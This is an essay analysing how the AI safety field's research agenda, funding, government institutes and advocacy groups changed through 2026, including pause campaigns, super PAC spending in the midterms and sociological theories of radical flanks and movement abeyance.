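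As a more concrete example of crowding out, Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, which place people in legislators' offices, and asked how many other views that left room for. There is less evidence of crowding out in conference papers. Silva counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, a fairly steady 5% to 7% of the total, though ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety.

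MIRI complains that the field neglects extinction risk. In June 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that nearly everyone in AI safety worked on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. The next month Soares argued that several researchers' plans each missed the hard part, keeping a system's aims reliable while its abilities grew rapidly. Both men had already lost hope in MIRI's own research, so they were not simply promoting their program over its rivals. But they may have been too quick to decide which problem was central. Researchers often approach a hard problem through easier ones, and they can at least find out that they are wrong by experimenting on existing models.

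The two complaints conflict less than they seem to. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva identified, only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, and only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about scheming, controlling untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. About 94% relied on automated measurements. Fear of extinction may have attracted money and people to the field, and many of those people may then have worked on whatever they could measure, which was often neither discrimination nor extinction.

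The figures don't prove this. An interpretability paper may be a serious attempt to detect a scheming model even if its abstract never mentions scheming, and METR and the AI companies publish most of their tests for dangerous capabilities outside these conferences. Gebru and MIRI can also both be right that researchers prefer tractable problems, but they would still fund very different work.

These are not the only two positions. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) observes that writers on ethics think social problems are harder than technical ones, yet believe developers can do something about the social ones. Writers on alignment think the technical problems are more tractable, but doubt that developers will manage to solve them. Someone could easily worry about both discrimination and extinction and not trust developers to address either.

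Career histories would be a better test of crowding out. If many people in safety jobs had left research on fairness or privacy, safety would have grown partly at the expense of that research. If most had come from general machine learning, safety would have grown mainly by recruiting people who worked on neither fairness nor privacy.

### Two government institutes change their names

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025. Neither institute had ever been an advocacy group, so they show what can happen to an agenda without that history.

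| Institute | Original remit | Remit after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Safety Institute, renamed AI Security Institute in February 2025 | Test advanced models, do basic safety research and share information. The tests were to cover misuse, loss of control, weak safeguards, and effects on society, including bias. | Concentrate on serious risks to security, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. |
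| United States: AI Safety Institute, renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 | Develop the science of AI safety, with attention to national security, public safety and individual rights. | Serve as industry's main contact for voluntary testing, study "demonstrable" risks such as cyber and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation. |

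Britain's institute narrowed its agenda by dropping bias as a focus, but it kept its work on loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million international fund for alignment research. The American institute both narrowed its agenda and changed direction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new center, CAISI, as a break with censorship and regulation imposed in the name of national security. That September, CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering cost, security and how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. The new remit thus included political bias in a rival country's models, though it had no obvious place for bias in hiring.

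The theories about professionals and donors add little here, because ministers wanted different work and announced it. Such direct commands are hard to find in the history of foundations. The changes also complicate the claim that fear of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. Officials in Washington dropped the word "safety" and the emphasis on individual rights at the same time, and their stated concern was American competitiveness.

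Silva notes that AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a company must add safeguards, converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, although NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes. DiMaggio and Powell would expect companies and governments to copy one another when nobody is sure what to measure. The frameworks may also converge because these are the dangers on which companies and governments find it easiest to agree.

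### Signs of a broader agenda

Some evidence points against narrowing. Bo and colleagues describe the growth of technical governance as a response to criticism that AI safety took too little account of society. Technical governance uses technical methods to make rules enforceable, for example by checking that a company has tested a model as it promised. *Position* argued in 2024 that regulators urgently needed such research and closer contact with the people who do it. Technical governance brings back remedies that a purely technical agenda leaves out, but Silva placed only 28 of the 2,182 conference papers on safety under technical governance and policy. Many governance researchers publish reports instead, so the field's share of all safety research is probably higher.

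The range of organizations has grown too. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes 2024 as a record year for founding them and estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national and international bodies began to pay for research. More funders don't necessarily mean more topics. If the new funders all prioritize the same security risks, a researcher who studies something else may be able to apply to more of them and still be turned down by each.

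Others want to change what counts as good evidence. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (July 2026) proposed a code of eight principles, one of which calls for independent verification of safety claims. Navaie also scored ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine discussed the limits of their findings, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie, the only scorer, has an interest in promoting the code. Even so, the result suggests that papers rarely cite such checks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 28% for the share that do.

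Norms like these could broaden the field by giving outsiders a recognized role in checking its work. They could also narrow it, because a small group with an odd idea may be unable to pay for an outside audit that a large laboratory can afford, and reviewers who apply the code strictly might then favor the laboratory. Navaie tries to limit this problem by applying different levels of scrutiny to different kinds of work. Checking whether that succeeds would require data on the kinds of papers reviewers reject, which conferences rarely publish.

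## Research organizations that returned to campaigning

Since 2023, several AI safety organizations known for research have asked governments to pause or ban some kinds of AI development, measures that much of the field had long avoided discussing. The Weber-Michels model predicts the opposite, that organizations with salaries to pay and donors to keep will grow more cautious. Either the model is wrong about these organizations, or something else outweighed their interest in stability.

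Public alarm is a more likely reason than new money for most of these organizations' return to campaigning. New money probably wasn't the cause for most of them, because FTX had collapsed in November 2022 and Open Philanthropy had paused most new commitments in this area. ChatGPT appeared the month FTX failed and GPT-4 followed in March 2023, so campaigners suddenly had an audience. But the same models also gave researchers evidence that AI was improving faster than they had expected, so timing alone can't show whether a group was responding to public opinion or to the technology.

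### Did research keep a cause alive?

Verta Taylor's study of American women's rights activism suggests that a quiet period need not be a retreat. Taylor used the word "abeyance" for a movement's survival on a small scale through years when the political climate is against it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reading list gives the five features Taylor found in groups that survive this way: temporality (they last for years), purposive commitment (they rely on people who will work for a cause they don't expect to win soon), exclusiveness (they admit few others), centralization (a small core makes the decisions) and culture (members share a way of life).

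Before 2023, AI safety had most of these features. MIRI worked on its problem for two decades, a few people led it throughout, and Less Wrong gave its supporters a common vocabulary and a social circle.

The comparison is poor in other ways. The activists Taylor studied preserved a cause that once had a mass following and had won the vote in 1920, whereas AI safety had no earlier wave of protest to preserve. The field was also growing fast, unlike a movement waiting out a hostile political climate. MIRI's leaders kept a concern alive and worked out what to do about it afterward. They were not saving a campaign for later, since their executive director had dismissed the idea of a ban in 2012.

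Several of the 2023 campaigns drew on people and ideas from AI safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares led MIRI's turn to policy themselves. Joep Meindertsma, the Dutch software entrepreneur who founded PauseAI in May 2023, first became worried after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Opposition to AI data centers, by contrast, grew out of local concerns, and people could join it without having heard of alignment. So research may have helped bring about the campaigns about extinction, but it had little to do with the data center campaigns, which later moved the most voters.

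### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have gone from funding research to demanding a ban. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave it $10 million, and that July it awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Its public statements became more demanding over the next ten years.

| Date | Statement | Request |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter on research priorities | More research on making AI robust and beneficial |
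| July 2015 | Open letter on autonomous weapons | A ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control |
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium if companies would not agree |
| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support |

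FLI, in the second row, did not return to campaigning, because it had campaigned all along. It called for a ban on a technology in the same month that it announced its research grants, and it helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of small killer drones.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter asked the leading AI laboratories to stop their most valuable work. Its January 2015 letter had not conflicted with the laboratories' interests, and many of their employees had signed it. By Andrews and Edwards's standard, a request that conflicts with nobody's interests is closer to public education than to advocacy.

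The 2025 statement's indefinite prohibition sounds more drastic than a six-month pause, but it applies to systems that nobody had built, while the pause would have interrupted training within weeks. None of the leading companies paused in 2023. Politicians and celebrities may find it easier to support a ban on a future technology because it disrupts less current work.

FLI's finances gave it unusual freedom. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who also gave to MIRI, donated cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. FLI could not have sold it all at that price, but the proceeds still made it independent of the field's professional grantmakers. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect such an organization to do as it liked. However, the gift came almost two years before the pause letter, and FLI first used some of it for research fellowships. MIRI also turned to campaigning, with far less money. FLI's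 large reserve probably made it easier to anger the AI industry, but it doesn't explain why FLI wanted to.

Voss and Sherman's account of militant unions also fits FLI badly. They found that unions changed after an internal crisis and the arrival of new leaders with outside experience. At FLI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who helped found it in 2014, signed both the early letters and the later ones.

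In 2026 Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations on four continents. FLI is on its steering committee with Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded, and three other organizations. The members include campaign groups, think tanks and an AI governance program at Oxford. The coalition's five areas of work include coordinating policy, designing alternative AI systems, and developing campaigns on messages "proven to move people from concern to action."

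A coalition this broad needs aims that all its members can accept. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair," and its five areas of work do not include a ban on superintelligence. FLI did not withdraw its 2025 statement in order to join, and an organization can pursue a moderate program with allies while keeping a more drastic demand of its own, so the coalition's moderation may not be the caution that Michels expected. The coalition's language of fairness also brings in some of the concerns that AI safety groups had left to AI ethics.

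### The newer campaign groups

PauseAI organizes volunteers and protests for an international halt to the most powerful general AI systems. ControlAI, based in London, works mainly by contacting legislators, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Stop AI used civil disobedience, and police arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. The three groups want similar things, but a research institute could appear beside ControlAI much more easily than beside Stop AI.

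Many of the people now opposing AI have other reasons. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes growing movements that include artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* opens with a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office against the race to build AI. It argues that the field may get what it wants only if it wins broader support.

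Established organizations have begun to make the same argument. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on high-impact careers, had long concentrated on getting talented people into full-time jobs. In November 2026, it published *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) in its newsletter, listing seven projects for people who would never take such a job. Wiblin thinks the public could have a larger effect than the AI companies. Large majorities already believe that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but Wiblin thinks they still need to see the issue as extremely important.

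Gage reports that in an NBC exit poll from the same month, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This only partly tests Wiblin's claim, because the question combined the two subjects. A voter worried about a nearby data center would have given the same answer as one worried about extinction, so Wiblin could still be right about concern over extinction.

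Vael Gates, who founded the campaign group Humans in Control and worked in grassroots advocacy full time, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that grassroots groups are "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, both as charities and as lobbying organizations. Gates thinks that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded area of all, given its urgency and potential, and that new money would be useful within weeks rather than months. Gates adds that leaders who are used to having little money stop considering ambitious plans, so their groups accomplish little. This presumably makes the groups look like a poor investment to the next donor.

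Most of the groups in the roundup wrote their own entries, and nobody independently verified the claims. The groups were appealing for funds, so they had a reason to describe their work generously. The entries are useful as a directory but are weak evidence that any particular group would use more money well. The general claim about funding is more believable because other evidence supports it. Green-Lowe counted far more researchers than advocates in Washington, and American foundations gave only about 3% of their money to grassroots organizing in the 2010s. These figures can't show how much the groups should receive, because that depends on what an extra organizer would achieve. Funders and campaigners have mostly guessed at this.

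One new project is designed to resist goal displacement. In November 2026 Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, circulated a plan for a membership group called Firebell. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposes that people join by endorsing a statement that AI poses a grave and urgent danger to humanity. Members would then "make noise" by talking to relatives, writing to politicians, or ringing bells, for example outside a laboratory that had taken a more dangerous step. Grace wants a single statement partly because it leaves less room for the message to drift.

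A different risk of the plan is that Firebell could gain members for years, and count that as success, while AI development continued as before. Its main call to action is to spread the message and recruit more members, and Grace is considering leaderboards for those who recruit the most. Membership is also easier to count than slower progress toward dangerous AI. The Townsend clubs similarly kept meeting after their pension plan no longer had a chance of being adopted. A second measure would help, such as how many legislators changed their positions after hearing from members. Ordinary members could also notice such a drift and leave, which few AI safety organizations have made possible.

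### What the election money bought

Campaigning for votes was new to the field. The committees were separate from the research institutes, as US law requires, but some of their donors worked in research organizations. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) names a Redwood Research employee and an OpenAI researcher. Personal donations to candidates let researchers act on their political beliefs while their institute keeps its reputation for neutrality, much as scientists in the 1960s did by founding separate political groups.

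The news site Transformer tracks the spending of super PACs on both sides. Its figures show how quickly the safety side overtook the industry.

| Total spent by | Safety and populist committees | Industry committees | Safety side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 10, 2026 | $3.6 million | $8.2 million | 30% |
| Late June | Nearly $28 million | $22 million | 56% |
| November 6 | $44.4 million | $27.9 million | 61% |

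Other counts differ because they include different things. Curi's mid-October figure of $48 million covers individual donors as well as groups. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's total of $79 million for both sides, compared with Transformer's $72.3 million. The committees' post-election reports were due on December 3 and may change the totals.

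Much of the money went to the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law, was a candidate. The Public First network, which favors stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and the industry's Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as quoted by Hashim and Irwin. Fortune (2026) concluded after 35 elections that AI companies were getting very little in return for their spending.

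In the November elections, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. Its wins came mostly in safe seats, where its money probably wasn't needed. Shortly before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The safety side's results look better but are hard to interpret. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centers helped them. Gage lists four Democrats who won with Public First's backing, while the Republicans it backed mostly lost. A Democratic wave would produce that pattern even if the money had no effect.

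The "AI populist" committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to defeat candidates rather than elect them, and all ten of their general election targets lost. Nine were Republicans, and a Democratic wave could explain their losses. The defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, is harder to explain that way, but one incumbent can lose for many reasons. A fairer test of the committees' effect would compare each target's result with those of other candidates from the same party in similar districts.

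It is also unclear how much of this money came from the movement. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) tied to the Public First committees, and its chief executive gave $1 million to the network. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White says the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the AI companies and investors that together gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups.

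Anthropic said its gift to Public First Action could not pay for election work, but the restriction may matter less than it seems. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) was published in June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million of its eventual $40 million. A group with that much money from other donors can spend Anthropic's gift on lobbying and staff, and use the other donations for elections.

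Guardrails Alliance has a better claim to be a movement organization, since tech workers and teachers' unions support it. It had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. On the other side, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The withdrawn gift was more than half of what the safety and populist committees spent in total.

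More money is likely to follow as employees of AI companies sell their shares. Leicht's *The Flood* compares this money to the flooding of the Nile, which fed Egypt only when people had dug channels to guide the water. It argues that AI safety money could save American AI politics but, as things stand, will not. Gates's complaint suggests that the comparison is apt, because groups that had to live from month to month have had little chance to build the staff and experience that large donations require.

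### Haines and the radical flank

Some researchers worry that loud campaigners will discredit them. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radicals help or harm its moderates. If the radicals frighten the public, people may turn against the moderates too. But donors or officials who fear disruption may also decide to support the moderates, who seem reasonable by comparison.

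In 1984, Herbert Haines tested whether militancy had caused a general backlash that cost moderate civil rights organizations outside support. He examined the income of civil rights organizations from 1957 to 1970, when parts of the movement were becoming more radical. Haines found that funding rose both for the movement as a whole and for the moderates, and concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money.

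The increase was very uneven. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison chart seven organizations, from the National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The scale has to reach $16 million a year to include the Urban League, but only $3.5 million for the other six. A large part of the growth therefore seems to have gone to the Urban League, a very moderate organization that received some of the Ford Foundation's biggest grants. That fits Haines's explanation, but it could also mean that a few funders became interested in civil rights and chose the safest recipient.

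The timing also doesn't prove that donors acted out of fear. The sit-ins and marches that drew attention to militants also drew attention to racial injustice, and donors could have been responding to the injustice. The later fall in funding that Jenkins and Eckert found doesn't reveal the donors' motives either. Donors who gave to reduce unrest would have stopped once the disruption died down, but so would donors who lost interest as press coverage declined. Income is also only one kind of success, and Haines's figures cannot show whether the moderates used the money to win anything.

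The argument about donors applies less well to AI safety than the argument about officials. The Ford Foundation may not have taken the Urban League seriously without the riots, but Coefficient Giving had been concerned about AI since 2015. Protest is more likely to influence a senator who has never thought about alignment. If protesters demand a complete halt, that senator may come to see mandatory testing as a moderate proposal.

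Whether a group is radical in its agenda or in its tactics may affect support for more moderate groups. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments about the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 people. A group's radical tactics increased support for a more moderate group in its movement, but a radical agenda did not. MIRI makes a radical demand by conventional means, so this result suggests that Stop AI's blockades should have done more than MIRI's proposed treaty to make an evaluator such as METR look moderate. However, the participants were reading descriptions of groups and had no reason to fear them.

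Fear is the most likely source of harm. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat it linked to someone formerly associated with Stop AI. An incident like that could make a company less willing to let outside researchers into the building, even those who have never been to a protest.

Partisanship might be another source. Curi reports that allies of President Trump had opened a "new front" against Anthropic and safety advocates connected with effective altruism, and that some Democrats thought Guardrails might help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate. But garrison (2026) argues in a short post, *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, that partisans do not damage a cause that is already popular. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders opposed a brand of surveillance camera, many right-wing commenters agreed with him while insisting they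 disliked him. This anecdote covers only people who chose to reply, and it concerns voters, while the institutes depend on a smaller group of officials who may care more about who their allies are.

### What would show that campaigners help or hurt research

A frightening AI incident could prompt both a wave of protests and more invitations for an institute to testify. Comparing similar places would help separate the effect of the protests from that of the incident. Suppose institutes testify at 10 hearings in a state in the six months before its first large AI protest and at 20 in the six months after. If the number in a neighboring state without protests rises from 10 to 19 over the same period, the protest accounts for at most about one extra hearing. If the neighbor stays at 10, the case for a positive effect is much stronger. Protests scheduled months ahead make the best test because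 they are less likely to be a response to that week's news.

An institute needs access to unreleased models as well as opportunities to testify. Campaigners could win it more hearings but also cause it to lose that access. Evaluators can start recording their access requests now, before anyone has a result to defend. With the dates and the companies' reasons for refusing, these records would show whether refusals became more common after blockades or hostile advertising.

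Campaigners can also hurt research without any backlash, by competing for the same staff and funders. If Gates persuades a donor to move $5 million from an interpretability group to protest organizers, research loses that money for an uncertain gain in political support. If the protests bring in donors who had never given to AI safety, the institutes lose nothing. This second outcome may be possible, since more than half of the donors to MIRI's last fundraiser were new. Asking them where else they had given, before and since, would show whether a campaign increases the field's total funding or only redistributes it.
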